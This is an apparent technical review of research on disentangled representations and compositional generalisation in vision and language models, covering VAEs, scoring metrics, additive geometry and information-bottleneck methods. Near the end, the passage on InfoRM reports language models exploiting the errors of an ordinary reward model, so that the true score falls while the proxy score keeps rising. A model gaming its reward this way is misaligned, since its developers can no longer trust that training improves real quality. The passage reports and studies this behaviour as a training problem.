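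β is 1 in an ordinary VAE and usually higher in the beta-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (Dittadi, 2023) explains why a higher β can separate factors. Averaged over the dataset, the penalty is the sum of three terms: the information that the variables carry about the image, the dependence between the variables, and the mismatch between each variable's overall distribution and the bell curve. The second term, called the total correlation, is zero only when the variables are independent. It is 0.83 for two normally distributed variables with a correlation of 0.9, so with β = 4 the encoder could lower the loss by 3.3 by making them independent.

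A higher β also penalises information about the image, so the encoder may drop a factor that affects few pixels. Dittadi saw this in images of a robot moving a cube. Some networks trained with β = 4 did not encode the cube's rotation and reconstructed the cube as a cylinder, which looks like a cube averaged over all its rotations. Two later methods, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, avoid some of this loss by increasing only the penalty on the total correlation.

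### Scoring disentanglement

Measuring disentanglement requires images with known factor values. A common score, called DCI disentanglement, trains one predictor per factor to recover that factor's value from the representation. It then records how much each predictor relies on each variable. For a given variable, let P_k be the share of its importance that belongs to factor k out of K factors. The variable's score is

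1 + Σ P_k · log_K P_k

A variable's score is 1 if it matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. With two factors, a variable whose importance is split 0.9 to 0.1 between them scores 0.53. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to more important variables.

Another score, the mutual information gap, is calculated for each factor. It takes the two variables that carry the most information about the factor, and divides the difference between those two amounts of information by the factor's entropy. If two variables encode shape equally well and encode nothing else, each gets a perfect DCI score, but the gap for shape is zero. A network can therefore do well on one published score and badly on another, and Dittadi notes that some of these differences are harder to explain.

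### Why unlabelled images are not enough

Independent variables need not correspond to the true factors. Suppose that two factors, z₁ and z₂, are independent and follow standard bell curves. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The rotated variables u₁ and u₂ are also independent and follow standard normal distributions, but each mixes both factors. A decoder that first reverses the rotation can produce the same images from u₁ and u₂ as another decoder does from z₁ and z₂, so we can't tell from unlabelled images alone which pair gives each factor its own variable.

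The argument works for any continuous factor, because a suitable function can stretch the factor into a bell curve, and after the rotation its inverse restores the original distributions. Locatello and colleagues used this idea in 2019 to prove that learning disentangled representations without supervision is impossible without some further assumption about the method or the data. In their experiments, the random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method.

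VAEs do make a kind of assumption, because the encoder's noise is independent for each variable. Dittadi suggests that this may explain why they sometimes separate factors anyway, but the assumption doesn't guarantee that they find the factors a designer wants.

Weak supervision can resolve the ambiguity without labels for factor values. Locatello and colleagues proposed training on pairs of images that differ in only a few factors. The method compares the encodings of the two images and treats the variables that differ most as changed. For each of the other variables, it averages the two images' distributions before the decoder reconstructs both images.

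This makes the rotated representation fail. Suppose z₁ changes from 0 to 2 while z₂ stays at 0. Then u₁ and u₂ both change from 0 to 1.41. If the method averages u₂, the decoder recovers the two factors as (0.5, −0.5) and (1.5, 0.5) instead of (0, 0) and (2, 0). With the unrotated variables, averaging z₂ changes nothing.

The pairs need to be quite informative in practice. In Dittadi's experiments, pairs that differed in one factor often gave perfect separation, but performance dropped sharply when every pair could differ in two factors.

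### New colours for the predictor or for the encoder

In *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) tested whether disentanglement helps on new data. They made a million simulated images of a robot finger and a cube, with seven factors: three joint angles and the cube's horizontal position, vertical position, rotation and colour. They trained 1,080 beta-VAEs, half on pairs of images that differed in one factor and half without supervision. Of the networks trained on pairs, 29% scored above 99% on DCI, a measure of disentanglement, while those trained without supervision learned entangled representations.

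They then froze each encoder and trained boosted decision trees or small neural networks to predict the factors from its representations. In the tests with new colours, they measured the error on every factor except colour.

| Encoder trained on | Predictor trained on | Test images | Link between disentanglement and lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cube colours | One of these colours | The other seven | Strong for trees, mild for neural networks |
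| Eight cube colours | Four of these colours | The other four | Strong for trees, mild for neural networks |
| Eight cube colours | All eight | Four new colours | Weak |
| Simulated images | Simulated images | Photographs of the real robot | Minor at best |

In the first two rows, the encoder was trained on every colour. If colour has its own variable, changing the cube from red to blue leaves the position variables unchanged, so a position predictor trained only on red cubes still works. Trees benefit most because each split uses a single variable, while a neural network can learn to separate mixed variables. In the last two rows, the inputs are new to the encoder as well as to the predictor, and the encoder's training doesn't ensure that an unfamiliar colour will change only the colour variable.

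Even the positive result may not be entirely due to disentanglement. Among the networks trained on pairs, those with higher scores also reconstructed images better, so they may have transferred better partly because they were better trained in general.

Adding noise to the training images greatly improved results when the data was new to the encoder and made no difference otherwise. With this noise, the predictors located the cube in real photographs with an average error below 5% of the cube's range on each axis. But Dittadi and colleagues had designed part of the noise to resemble the lighting in those photographs, so the shift to real images was not completely unforeseen.

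### Leaving out combinations of factors

Disentanglement should be more useful when familiar values of the factors appear in a new combination than when a value itself, such as a colour, is new. Earlier studies had reported success with new combinations, such as drawing a room with wall, floor and object colours that had not appeared together in training, but it was often unclear how many related combinations the training data had included.

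In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) withheld progressively larger sets of combinations of factor values from training. One of their datasets, dSprites, contains images of white squares, ellipses and hearts that vary in size, rotation and position on a black background. The networks had to reconstruct the withheld images.

| What training left out | Example | Share of images left out | Result |
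|---|---|---|---|
| One combination of all five factors | Ellipses in one corner, within one range of sizes and rotations | About 0.4% | Success |
| Every image with a certain pair of values | Squares on the right half | About 17% | Failure |
| A range of values of one factor | Any shape on the right half | About 50% | Failure |

The networks were ordinary VAEs, beta-VAEs and FactorVAEs with various penalties. Their disentanglement scores varied widely, but this made no difference to which tests they passed. On the first test, the entangled networks tended to give better reconstructions, because a strong penalty made the decoder draw small ellipses as circles. On the second, entangled networks tended to draw a blob in the right place, while disentangled ones drew a familiar shape there instead of the square. The results were similar on 3DShapes, a dataset of coloured solids in a room.

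None of the trained networks was perfectly disentangled, so Montero and colleagues also removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true factor values. This decoder's average loss on the withheld images was lower, but it still failed to draw the missing combinations, so imperfect disentanglement can't explain the failure.

They considered whether plain reconstruction did too little to make the networks combine factors. In a second task, a network received two images and the name of a factor, and had to redraw the first image with that factor taken from the second. This produced highly disentangled representations without a stronger penalty. When training left out a single combination, the loss was 13.7 on the withheld images and 36.6 on the training images. The loss on the withheld images rose to 346.1 when training left out a pair of values (50.1 on the training images), and to 19,138.8 when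 it left out a range of one factor (31.7 on the training images).

Montero and colleagues conclude that the networks succeed when the missing image closely resembles the training images. Perhaps the last test should not count against disentanglement, since a separate position variable doesn't determine how a decoder handles values absent from training. The second test is the important one, because squares and right-hand positions each appeared in the training images.

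Earlier evidence from networks that process words was mixed. Montero and colleagues cite a short-term memory network that could recall lists containing new words only when it had learned separate units for letters. They also cite a later language experiment in which entangled and disentangled representations both generalised once the training set was rich enough.

### The same problem across model families

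These tests all involved drawing images. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested the opposite task, reading the factor values from an image. They trained more than 2,000 networks using 17 approaches, including beta-VAEs, three weakly supervised disentanglement methods, ordinary supervised networks, architectures designed to handle rotation or position, and networks pretrained on ImageNet. For the disentanglement methods, they froze the encoder and trained a small network to predict the factors from its representation.

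The test images had combinations of factors that were missing from training (large hearts and small squares, after training on small hearts and large squares), values between those seen in training, or values beyond them. Every approach did poorly, and performance fell further on more realistic images. When a factor had a value outside the training range, the networks tended to predict one inside it.

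However, when only one factor had an unfamiliar value, predictions of the others stayed accurate. This was also true of methods without a disentanglement penalty, so a network may keep factors reasonably separate without being designed to. Because the errors were mostly limited to the unfamiliar factor, accuracy averaged over all factors can hide a complete failure on the one that matters.

### Whether the encoder or the decoder fails

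A reconstruction can be wrong because the encoder gives the new image the wrong values or because the decoder draws the image badly from the right values. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these causes. They trained networks to transfer a factor between images, selected those with disentanglement scores typically above 0.95, and plotted where the encoder placed the withheld combinations.

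The encoder's output was already wrong. For squares on the right of the image, it gave values close to those of shapes it had seen there, usually with the correct position but the wrong shape.

Because the encoder and decoder were trained together, a bad decoder might have caused the encoder's errors. *Lost in Latent Space* reports two tests of this. In the first, Montero and colleagues trained the encoder alone to output the true factor values, and it still misplaced the withheld combinations. In the second, they trained a decoder on the complete dSprites dataset, including squares on the right, then froze it and trained a new encoder without those squares. The new encoder still failed in most cases. These results, together with those from the earlier decoder that received the true factor values, show that either half can fail even when the other is as good as possible.

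The failures depended on which factors the missing combination involved. The colours of the floor and wall affect different pixels, so a network can learn each separately, but shape and position jointly determine the same pixels. The table gives results for Wasserstein autoencoders, a variant of the VAE with a looser constraint on the representation. Each row shows the more disentangled of two versions, and losses can be compared only within a row.

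| Withheld combination | Factors affect the same pixels | Disentanglement score | Training loss | Loss on withheld images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, squares on the right | Yes | 0.98 | 2.0 | 45.1 |
| 3DShapes, blue or purple pills | Yes | 1.00 | 5.9 | 214.4 |
| MPI3D, cylinders in half of the robot arm's positions | Yes | 0.98 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| 3DShapes, certain pairs of floor and wall colours | No | 0.97 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
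| MPI3D, cylinders or spheres on a salmon background | No | 0.97 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

The pattern is clear on 3DShapes, but the test with floor and wall colours also withheld only about half as many images as the one with pills. This difference probably doesn't fully explain the pattern, because on MPI3D the easier test withheld slightly more images than the harder one. Loss sometimes rose sharply on the easier tests too. The other version of the network for floor and wall colours had a disentanglement score of 0.95, but its loss rose from 5.9 to 32.9.

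Montero and colleagues also tested another decoder architecture, the spatial broadcast decoder, which earlier researchers had found to generalise. When the only shape was a circle and no training image had one in the middle, the encoder placed the missing circles correctly, and the loss rose only from 116 to 158. The model failed when they added a second shape and withheld just one of the two from the middle. Two other methods, one with discrete variables for shape and one that represents each factor as a group of transformations, also failed when shape was part of the missing combination.

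### How a decoder can memorise combinations

Training only determines a decoder's output for the combinations of factor values in the training data. For example, a decoder might produce 2 × 2 images in which one bright pixel marks the position (x, y), with only (1,1), (1,2) and (2,1) covered in training. The decoder can fit these perfectly by storing three images, so giving it x and y as separate inputs doesn't determine its output for (2,2).

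The simplest way to use the separate inputs is to add a contribution from x to one from y. The output for (2,2) must then be

image(1,2) + image(2,1) − image(1,1)

This is bright at (1,2) and (2,1), where one coordinate is correct, and dark at (2,2), where the bright pixel should be. The same formula works for floor and wall colours. If training covers all but one combination of two floor colours and two wall colours, adding the two images that each share one colour with the missing image and subtracting the third gives exactly the right picture. Addition is enough when factors affect different pixels, but a pixel that marks a position should be bright only when both x and y match.

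Larger networks make a similar mistake. In *Compositional Generalization Requires More Than Disentangled Representations*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to draw a blurred spot at a given position, but withheld all positions in the middle of the image. They supplied x and y separately in several formats, including single numbers and lists with one active entry. With every format, the decoders failed on the middle positions, often drawing several spots instead of one.

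The network's output was close to the sum of two other outputs, one produced from the correct x input and the average of all the y inputs, and the other from the correct y input and the average of all the x inputs. The network was therefore combining memorised images that matched either coordinate, but the task required an image that matched both.

Liang and colleagues also measured how the separation between x and y changed from layer to layer. They computed how a layer's activations move when x changes slightly and when y changes slightly. If a and b are these two movements, their score is

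1 − |a·b| / (‖a‖² + ‖b‖²)

The score is 1 when the movements are at right angles and 0.5 when they are identical. The inputs were perfectly separate, but the score fell through the layers, and the representation became most distorted around the withheld positions. A disentanglement score measured at the input would not show this loss of separation.

### Keeping factors separate up to the output

Liang and colleagues found two remedies in this task. The first changes the architecture so that each value of x and each value of y has its own learned two-dimensional pattern, and penalises complicated patterns. Each pattern is a sum of simpler ones, each made by multiplying a column of numbers by a row of numbers. One penalty concentrates the sum in a few terms. Another reduces variation within the rows and columns, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular positions.

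The version without penalties had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on withheld ones. Adding only the first penalty reduced the error on withheld positions slightly. Adding only the second reduced it much more but increased the error on familiar positions. With both penalties, the error on withheld positions was lowest and the error on familiar ones stayed low. The version without penalties also had the separate inputs and patterns, so these were not enough by themselves.

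The second remedy adds training images that show only one factor, with a vertical stripe for each x and a horizontal stripe for each y. In the 2 × 2 example, summing the stripes for x = 2 and y = 2 gives a value of 2 at (2,2) and 1 at two other pixels, so the largest value is now in the right place. A network trained only on stripes drew a cross of two stripes at each withheld position. After it was also trained on a few spots outside the middle, it drew proper spots at the withheld positions.

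An image with sides of N pixels has 2N possible stripes. Without stripes, the number of spot images needed to reach 90% accuracy grew in proportion to N³, so doubling N doubles the number of stripes but multiplies the number of spot images needed by eight. This comparison somewhat favours stripes, because the accuracy measure checks only the location of the darkest pixel, so a cross can count as correct even though it is not a spot.

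Stripes also cross the middle of the image, so training on them teaches the decoder to fill pixels that the training spots rarely or never reached. The remedy therefore adds missing information and does not just rearrange what the network already had. It would be hard to do the same for the squares in dSprites, because no image can show a square without a position. Liang and colleagues leave open whether large models and natural images behave the same way.

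Researchers have made some progress on the harder combinations. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) reports that Slot Attention, an architecture that represents each object separately, solved tests that earlier models had failed, in which pairs of values were withheld from training. Slot Attention still struggled when familiar shapes appeared in new rotations.

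## Giving factors parallel and orthogonal directions

A linear head can use a factor that is spread over many variables instead of having its own, as long as changing the factor always moves the representation in the same direction. For example, rotating a disentangled representation by 45 degrees mixes its variables, but each factor keeps a single direction, at right angles to the others. Recent theory gives conditions under which such directions are necessary or sufficient for combinatorial generalisation. Researchers have tried to impose them through the architecture or a penalty, with some success in narrow tests.

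### The additive form

A representation is additive if it is a sum of one vector per factor value:

z(colour, shape) = u(colour) + v(shape)

If the representation is additive, three combinations determine a fourth. For example, the blue circle must lie at red circle + blue square − red square. With ten factors of five values each, 50 vectors describe all 9.8 million combinations. Additivity is a slightly stronger condition than a perfect parallelism score, because the step from red to blue must have the same length for every shape, as well as the same direction.

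Being able to decode every factor is a much weaker property than having parallel directions for each factor. In the bent layout described earlier, a straight line separates the colours, but the step from red to blue depends on the shape, so the positions can't be written as a colour vector plus a shape vector. A head trained on all four combinations of colour and shape can find the line, but a head trained on only three may not.

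Additivity doesn't guarantee transfer either. The table shows the results of training a colour head on three of the four combinations and testing it on the fourth, with each combination held out in turn. The red square is at (0,0) and the blue square at (1,0) throughout. Each head uses the max-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Gradient descent with the usual cross-entropy loss approaches this boundary when a linear head can separate the classes.

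| Layout | Red circle | Blue circle | Additive | Cosine between colour and shape steps | Missing combination classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | (0,1) | (1,1) | Yes | 0 | 4 of 4 |
| Slightly slanted | (0.25,1) | (1.25,1) | Yes | 0.24 | 4 of 4 |
| Slanted | (1,1) | (2,1) | Yes | 0.71 | 2 of 4 |
| Bent | (0,1) | (0,2) | No | Varies | 1 of 4, with one tie |

The slanted layout fails in two cases because, as before, changing the shape also moves a point along the colour direction. In the parallel layout, the boundary stays at x = 0.5 whichever combination is missing. In the slightly slanted layout, the boundary moves, but never far enough to cause an error. For example, it moves to x = 0.75 when the blue square is missing.

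### What generalisation requires under standard training

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) examines what must be true of a representation if linear heads generalise from some combinations to all of them. It states three requirements. Divisibility means that the heads can produce every combination of answers, so each combination has its own region of the representation space. Transferability means that heads trained on any permitted set of combinations classify all combinations correctly. Stability means that heads trained on different permitted sets also give the same probabilities.

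Their theorem assumes a fixed encoder, k factors with two values each, and linear heads trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy. It covers two rules for the permitted training sets: a set contains either any 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, one more than half, or one central combination and the k combinations that differ from it in a single factor. With ten factors, these sets have 513 and 11 of the 1,024 combinations, respectively. If all three requirements hold under either rule, the representation must be additive, and the steps for different factors must be orthogonal.

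The proof is easiest to follow with the smaller sets.

1. In each set, only one example differs from the centre in colour. Scale the colour head so that the nearest examples on either side of its boundary score 1 and −1. The lone example must be one of these.
2. Every combination is the lone example in some permitted set, and stability makes the colour head the same for all sets. Every combination therefore scores exactly 1 or −1 for colour, and changing its shape never changes that score.
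3. The head's weight vector w points along the shortest line from the lone example to the weighted averages of the other examples. Compare the sets centred on two combinations that differ only in colour, and let a and b be the weights that their nearest averages give to the example with a different shape. The shape scores are consistent only if a + b = 0. Neither weight can be negative, so both are zero, and the same holds for every other factor. The shortest line therefore joins the two combinations themselves, and changing the colour always moves the representation by 2w/‖w‖².
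4. By the same argument, changing the shape moves the representation along the shape head's weight vector. This leaves the colour score unchanged, so the two weight vectors are orthogonal.

The argument depends on stability because perfect accuracy doesn't require exact orthogonality. In the slightly slanted layout, the colour and shape heads are both right for every choice of three training combinations, although the factors are not orthogonal. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation. It also depends on rescaling the heads, as in step 1, because gradient descent on separable classes keeps increasing the weights. Without rescaling, the probabilities would approach 0 or 1 and eventually agree in any layout that transfers.

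Conversely, if a representation is additive over all combinations and its factors are orthogonal, heads trained on any of the permitted sets classify every combination correctly. Any line from a red example to a blue one is then the colour step plus an orthogonal part. By Pythagoras' theorem, the line is at least as long as the colour step, so one training pair that differs only in colour determines the boundary.

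Neither result shows that imposing this geometry would improve generalisation. The converse assumes that the encoder already puts unseen combinations in the correct places, but a penalty can act only on combinations in the training data. An encoder could satisfy the penalty on all of those and still misplace a new one, as Montero and colleagues' encoders misplaced squares on the right of the image.

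A representation needs at least k dimensions to hold k binary factors, because k flat boundaries have to divide the space into 2^k regions. For example, three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three binary factors need eight. The minimum stays at k however many values each factor has, because a factor such as size can spread its values along one line. But if a head must give one fixed score to every match and another to every mismatch, ten factors with 20 values each need 191 dimensions instead of ten.

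### Measurements on pretrained vision models

Uselis and colleagues measured how close existing networks come to this geometry. They tested versions of CLIP, the similar SigLIP, and DINO, which learns from images without captions. To estimate the vector for a factor value, they averaged the representations of all images with that value. They calculated the fraction of the variance in the representations that sums of these vectors explain, where 1 means a perfectly additive representation. They included only directions that linear probes use, and whitened the representations so that a few high-variance directions could not dominate the result.

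The pretrained networks scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. A high score doesn't guarantee transfer, at least with few combinations, since the bent layout above would score 0.83. Steps for the same factor had an average cosine of about 0.54. Steps for different factors had an average cosine of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. The representations of pretrained networks are therefore closer to orthogonal than to additive.

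In each of three datasets, Uselis and colleagues found that networks with higher additivity scores generalised better. They trained probes on 10% of the combinations and measured their accuracy on a different 10%. Some of this correlation could come from how the score is calculated, because a probe that has picked up noise both classifies badly and adds a noisy direction to the calculation. The networks also differ in size, data and training method, so the correlation doesn't show that additivity caused the better accuracy.

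### Training on more combinations

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, suggests that ordinary training can produce additive representations if the data are varied enough. They trained ResNet-50 networks from random weights to recognise two factors in each image, such as a digit and its colour. When each factor had three values and each value appeared in training with two of the other factor's three values, accuracy was close to 100% on familiar combinations, but digit recognition was about 78 percentage points lower on unseen ones.

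Adding more images of the same combinations helped little, while adding new combinations helped much more. With only one combination per value, accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60 to 80 points lower after a fourfold increase in the number of images.

| Share of combinations in training | Probe trained on all combinations | Accuracy on unseen combinations | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 10% | Under 80% | About chance | Factors entangled |
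| About 25% to 75% | 100% | 60% to 80% | Additive structure starting to appear |
| Above 75% | 100% | Over 90% on most datasets | Additivity above 0.8, factors nearly orthogonal |

The middle row shows the difference between decoding and additivity. A probe trained on every combination decoded both factors perfectly, but the network's own heads often failed on new combinations. Strongly additive representations appeared only when training already covered most combinations, which is when they are least needed. The accuracies are also biased upwards, because Uselis and colleagues chose which checkpoint to report using the unseen combinations.

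Varied data can be hard to find even in very large datasets. In LAION-400M, which contains 400 million captioned images, many plausible adjective-noun pairs, such as "melted apple", appear rarely or never.

Uselis and colleagues proved in 2025 that if a representation is additive, training a linear head on two combinations per value is enough for it to classify all the rest correctly. This requires the vectors for two factors with n values each to span 2n − 1 dimensions. With 100 values per factor, the head would need only 200 of the 10,000 combinations.

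Suppose that training includes red squares, red circles, blue circles, blue triangles, green triangles and green squares. The position of the missing red triangle is

red circle − blue circle + blue triangle

This works because the training combinations link all the colours and shapes. If red and blue occurred only with squares and circles, and green and yellow only with triangles and stars, the training data would not determine the position of a red triangle. So two combinations per value are enough only if all the combinations form one connected set.

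The condition on dimensions is also hard to meet. A factor such as size may have many values along one line, and in the 2026 measurements, factors with ordered values usually occupied four dimensions or fewer. When the researchers estimated the vectors of pretrained networks from two combinations per value, accuracy on unseen combinations exceeded 90% for some factors, but no network was accurate on all factors. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2 on shape.

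### Additive decoders

Designers can also build additivity into a network. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, divide an autoencoder's representation into blocks, give each block its own decoder, and add the resulting images:

image = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + …

Here the network adds images instead of representations. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that if such a network reconstructs its training images perfectly, each block represents one of the true groups of factors. The network can then generate an image for any new combination of block values, as long as each value occurred in training. Unlike many earlier results of this kind, the proof doesn't require the factors to be independent.

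The guarantee requires the true images to be sums of this form, and the designer to know how many factors there are and how to group them. The training combinations must form one connected region, and different values of a block must produce different images. The images must also change in a sufficiently nonlinear way as the factors change. If they changed linearly, a rotated representation would fit them equally well, the same ambiguity that affects variational autoencoders.

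In one test, each image showed two coloured balls at different heights, and the training set left out every image with both balls in the upper half. The additive decoder could draw the missing images, but an ordinary decoder couldn't. A score out of 100 measured how well the representation matched the balls' true heights. Over ten runs, the additive version averaged 91.5 on the training distribution and 89.5 on the missing combinations, while the ordinary version averaged 70.6 and 73.7.

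An additive decoder can't represent one object hiding another, so Lachapelle and colleagues removed images of overlapping balls when the balls could also move sideways. A single object's shape and position also determine the same pixels, so the decoder would have to put both in one block, and the guarantee doesn't cover new combinations within a block. Additive decoders could therefore help with new arrangements of separate objects, but not with the squares on the right that other autoencoders failed on.

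### A penalty on difference vectors

GeoStruct, a penalty that Zeng and Wang added to language models, acts directly on the representation. In their guessing game, a model sees one of four made-up words, such as "baf", and answers left or right. A correct answer earns $25 or $5, and a wrong one earns nothing. The game alternates between two sets of rules over 10 to 16 blocks, and each switch reverses the correct answer for every word.

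The model usually makes an error on the first word after a switch, and it can learn from that error. Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if accuracy on the next word not yet seen since the switch was significantly above chance.

The penalty is calculated in four steps.

1. The model reads records of complete sessions, and the method takes its hidden state just after each word appears.
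2. The method sorts these states into eight groups by the current rule set, the correct answer and the reward for it, then averages each group.
3. For each of these three properties, it subtracts the averages of groups that differ only in that property. This gives four difference vectors per property.
4. The loss increases as the cosines between these four vectors fall below 1.

This makes the steps for each property parallel, but doesn't require them to have equal lengths or to be orthogonal to the steps for other properties. Zeng and Wang trained small added matrices (LoRA) on this loss alone. For comparison, they trained the same models to predict the answers and outcomes in the session records, with no penalty on geometry.

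| Training | Sessions showing inference | Accuracy on the next new word after a switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 45% |
| GeoStruct | 43.2% | 63% |
| Ordinary training on session records | 76.1% | 77% |

Ordinary training was much more effective. It also raised the parallelism score of the steps between rule sets from 0.481 to 0.638, although its loss had no term for parallelism.

GeoStruct raised accuracy on the next new word most when applied to the upper third of the layers, by 20.6 points. The gain was 17.8 points for all layers, 16.6 for the middle third and a statistically insignificant 4.8 for the lower third. This fits the pattern before training, when the direction for the rule set was most consistent in the upper layers, especially in sessions that showed inference. With the penalty on the upper layers, the parallelism score there reached about 0.87, but the gain in accuracy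 was still well below the 32 points from ordinary training, which suggests that consistent directions were not enough on their own.

GeoStruct also used labels for the correct answer and the current rule set, which a model playing the game isn't given and has to infer. Someone has to supply these labels, although Zeng and Wang describe the method as needing no additional annotations. The loss never trained the model to output the correct answer, but it did group hidden states by that answer, so some of the benefit could come from the labels rather than from parallel directions. Zeng and Wang don't report training with shuffled labels, which would help to separate the two explanations.

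The test was also close to the training data, since it used new sessions of the same game with the same format and reversal of rules. For ordinary training, Zeng and Wang tested the model on made-up words that it hadn't been trained on, but they don't say whether they did so for GeoStruct. By the third block of a session, the model had usually seen every word under both sets of rules. The experiment therefore measures how quickly a model switches between known rules, and doesn't show whether the penalty would help with a new game or with combinations absent from training.

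### Preserving composition in small transformers

*Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026) allows representations to be combined by any rule that a small auxiliary model can learn, not only by addition. A homomorphism is a map that preserves an operation. Here, it means that one fixed rule should compute the representation of "jump twice" from the representations of its parts, and the same rule should work for "walk twice". The homomorphism error is the average squared distance between the rule's output and the actual representation.

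An and Du trained transformers with 128-number representations to turn commands such as "look then walk" into sequences of actions. The training commands contained at most two actions in most experiments, while the test commands contained 5 to 12. This tests generalisation to longer inputs made of familiar parts. Models with one to ten layers did about equally well, with accuracy of roughly 40% to 60%.

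Inserting up to 15 meaningless words into the training data lowered average accuracy on clean test commands from about 47% to 42%. Over the same range, the homomorphism error for words such as "twice" rose from about 0.002 to 0.012. A curve fitted to the averages at each noise level explained 73% of the variation in accuracy. But the noise could have caused both changes independently, so this doesn't show that the error itself made the models less accurate.

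An and Du then added the error to the training loss at two layers of a four-layer model. This reduced the error and improved accuracy on the longer commands (p = 0.023 over five random seeds). They plot the individual results but don't state the average gain, so it is hard to judge how useful the penalty is.

It is also unclear why the penalty helped. The target representation for "jump twice" is the average of the hidden states for "jump" and "twice", and the auxiliary network receives both as inputs. The network can therefore reach zero error by learning to average them, no matter how the transformer represents the words. Until then, the penalty can change the transformer, for instance by favouring smaller hidden states, which tend to give smaller squared errors. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that preserving composition helps a model to generalise.

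## Architectural bottlenecks

A bottleneck restricts what the head receives from every input, including new ones, whereas a penalty on the representation acts only on training examples. This helps if the bottleneck blocks information that would mislead the head on new data, but hurts if it blocks information the task needs. The bottlenecks below let through a limited number of bits, a list of named concepts, codes from a fixed list, one vector per object, or only the similarities between items.

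### A limited number of bits

The mutual information I(A;B) is the number of bits of uncertainty about B that knowing A removes. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, trained a representation Z to keep information about the label Y while limiting its information about the input X:

maximise I(Z;Y) − β · I(X;Z)

These quantities are hard to compute, so Alemi and colleagues maximised a bound instead. Their network has the same added noise and penalty for departing from a bell curve as a variational autoencoder, but it predicts the label instead of reconstructing the input. Keeping a detail that doesn't help predict the label therefore increases the penalty without improving the prediction. Alemi and colleagues reported that these networks generalised better than ones trained with other regularisers and were more robust to small input changes designed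 to fool them.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, used this bottleneck in reward models. A linear layer turns the hidden state into means and standard deviations for up to 128 variables, and a small network turns a noisy sample of these variables into a score. The loss for a pair of answers is

L_reward + β · (K_c + K_r)

where L_reward is the usual reward-model loss, and K_c and K_r are the bell-curve penalties for the preferred and rejected answers. The loss approximates an objective that rewards information about people's preferences and penalises all other information about the text.

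The training data determine what this objective removes. Suppose that people prefer the more accurate of two answers 80% of the time and the longer one 70% of the time, and that the two tendencies are independent once we know which answer they chose. Knowing which answer is more accurate gives 0.28 bits about the choice. Also knowing which is longer raises this to 0.35 bits, but adds 0.88 bits unrelated to the choice. If the representation must keep each feature whole or drop it, keeping only accuracy is best for any β between 0.09 and 0.39. If we swap the two percentages, keeping only length is best for the same values of β. The bottleneck therefore removes weak predictors, and can keep a shortcut that predicts preferences well in training.

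In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested the method with four base models. They trained the reward models on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, then measured accuracy on four benchmarks from other sources. Each cell gives the accuracy of an ordinary reward model, then that of one with the bottleneck.

| Base model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | TruthfulQA | HelpSteer |
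|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.9% → 68.7% | 62.1% → 63.3% | 40.6% → 46.9% | 57.6% → 60.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 68.9% → 71.2% | 61.1% → 61.5% | 44.0% → 45.3% | 59.8% → 62.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.0% → 72.1% | 61.8% → 62.2% | 47.9% → 50.4% | 60.3% → 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% → 78.5% | 65.6% → 66.2% | 53.9% → 54.5% | 59.7% → 62.3% |

The bottleneck helped in all 16 comparisons, with a median gain of 1.7 points. In-distribution accuracy changed by no more than 0.4 points, except for a gain of 2.4 points on harmlessness with Llama3-8B. One would expect this pattern if the bottleneck removed features that work only on the training source. Most of the gains are small, though, and the comparison doesn't include the variation across repeated training runs.

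The benefit also appeared when language models were trained against the reward model and could learn to exploit its errors. In the 2024 experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model supplied the true scores, and Miao and colleagues reversed a quarter of the training labels. With an ordinary reward model, the true score eventually fell while the reward model's own score kept rising, but with the bottleneck both kept rising. The language models also gave much shorter answers when trained against the bottleneck version. This may be because the bottleneck had filtered out a preference for length, but a model that exploits fewer errors of any kind might also give shorter answers.

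On harmlessness prompts, models trained with the bottleneck lost more comparisons than they won against models trained on an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, as judged by GPT-4. With Qwen2.5-7B, the bottleneck version won 29.7% of the comparisons and lost 37.8%. With Llama3-8B, it won 25.1% and lost 27.3%.

Miao and colleagues therefore added a second penalty while training the language model. If s is the bottleneck representation of an answer, and m and C are the mean and covariance of these representations before reinforcement learning, the penalty is proportional to

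√((s − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (s − m))

This distance divides a move by the standard deviation along its direction, so a move of 1 counts as 10 where the standard deviation is 0.1 and as 0.5 where it is 2. With the penalty, the Qwen model won 33.9% of comparisons and lost 27.1%, and the Llama3 model won 42.1% and lost 18.8%. The method relies on the bottleneck because unusual positions in an ordinary reward model's representation didn't reliably indicate bad answers.

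### Named concepts

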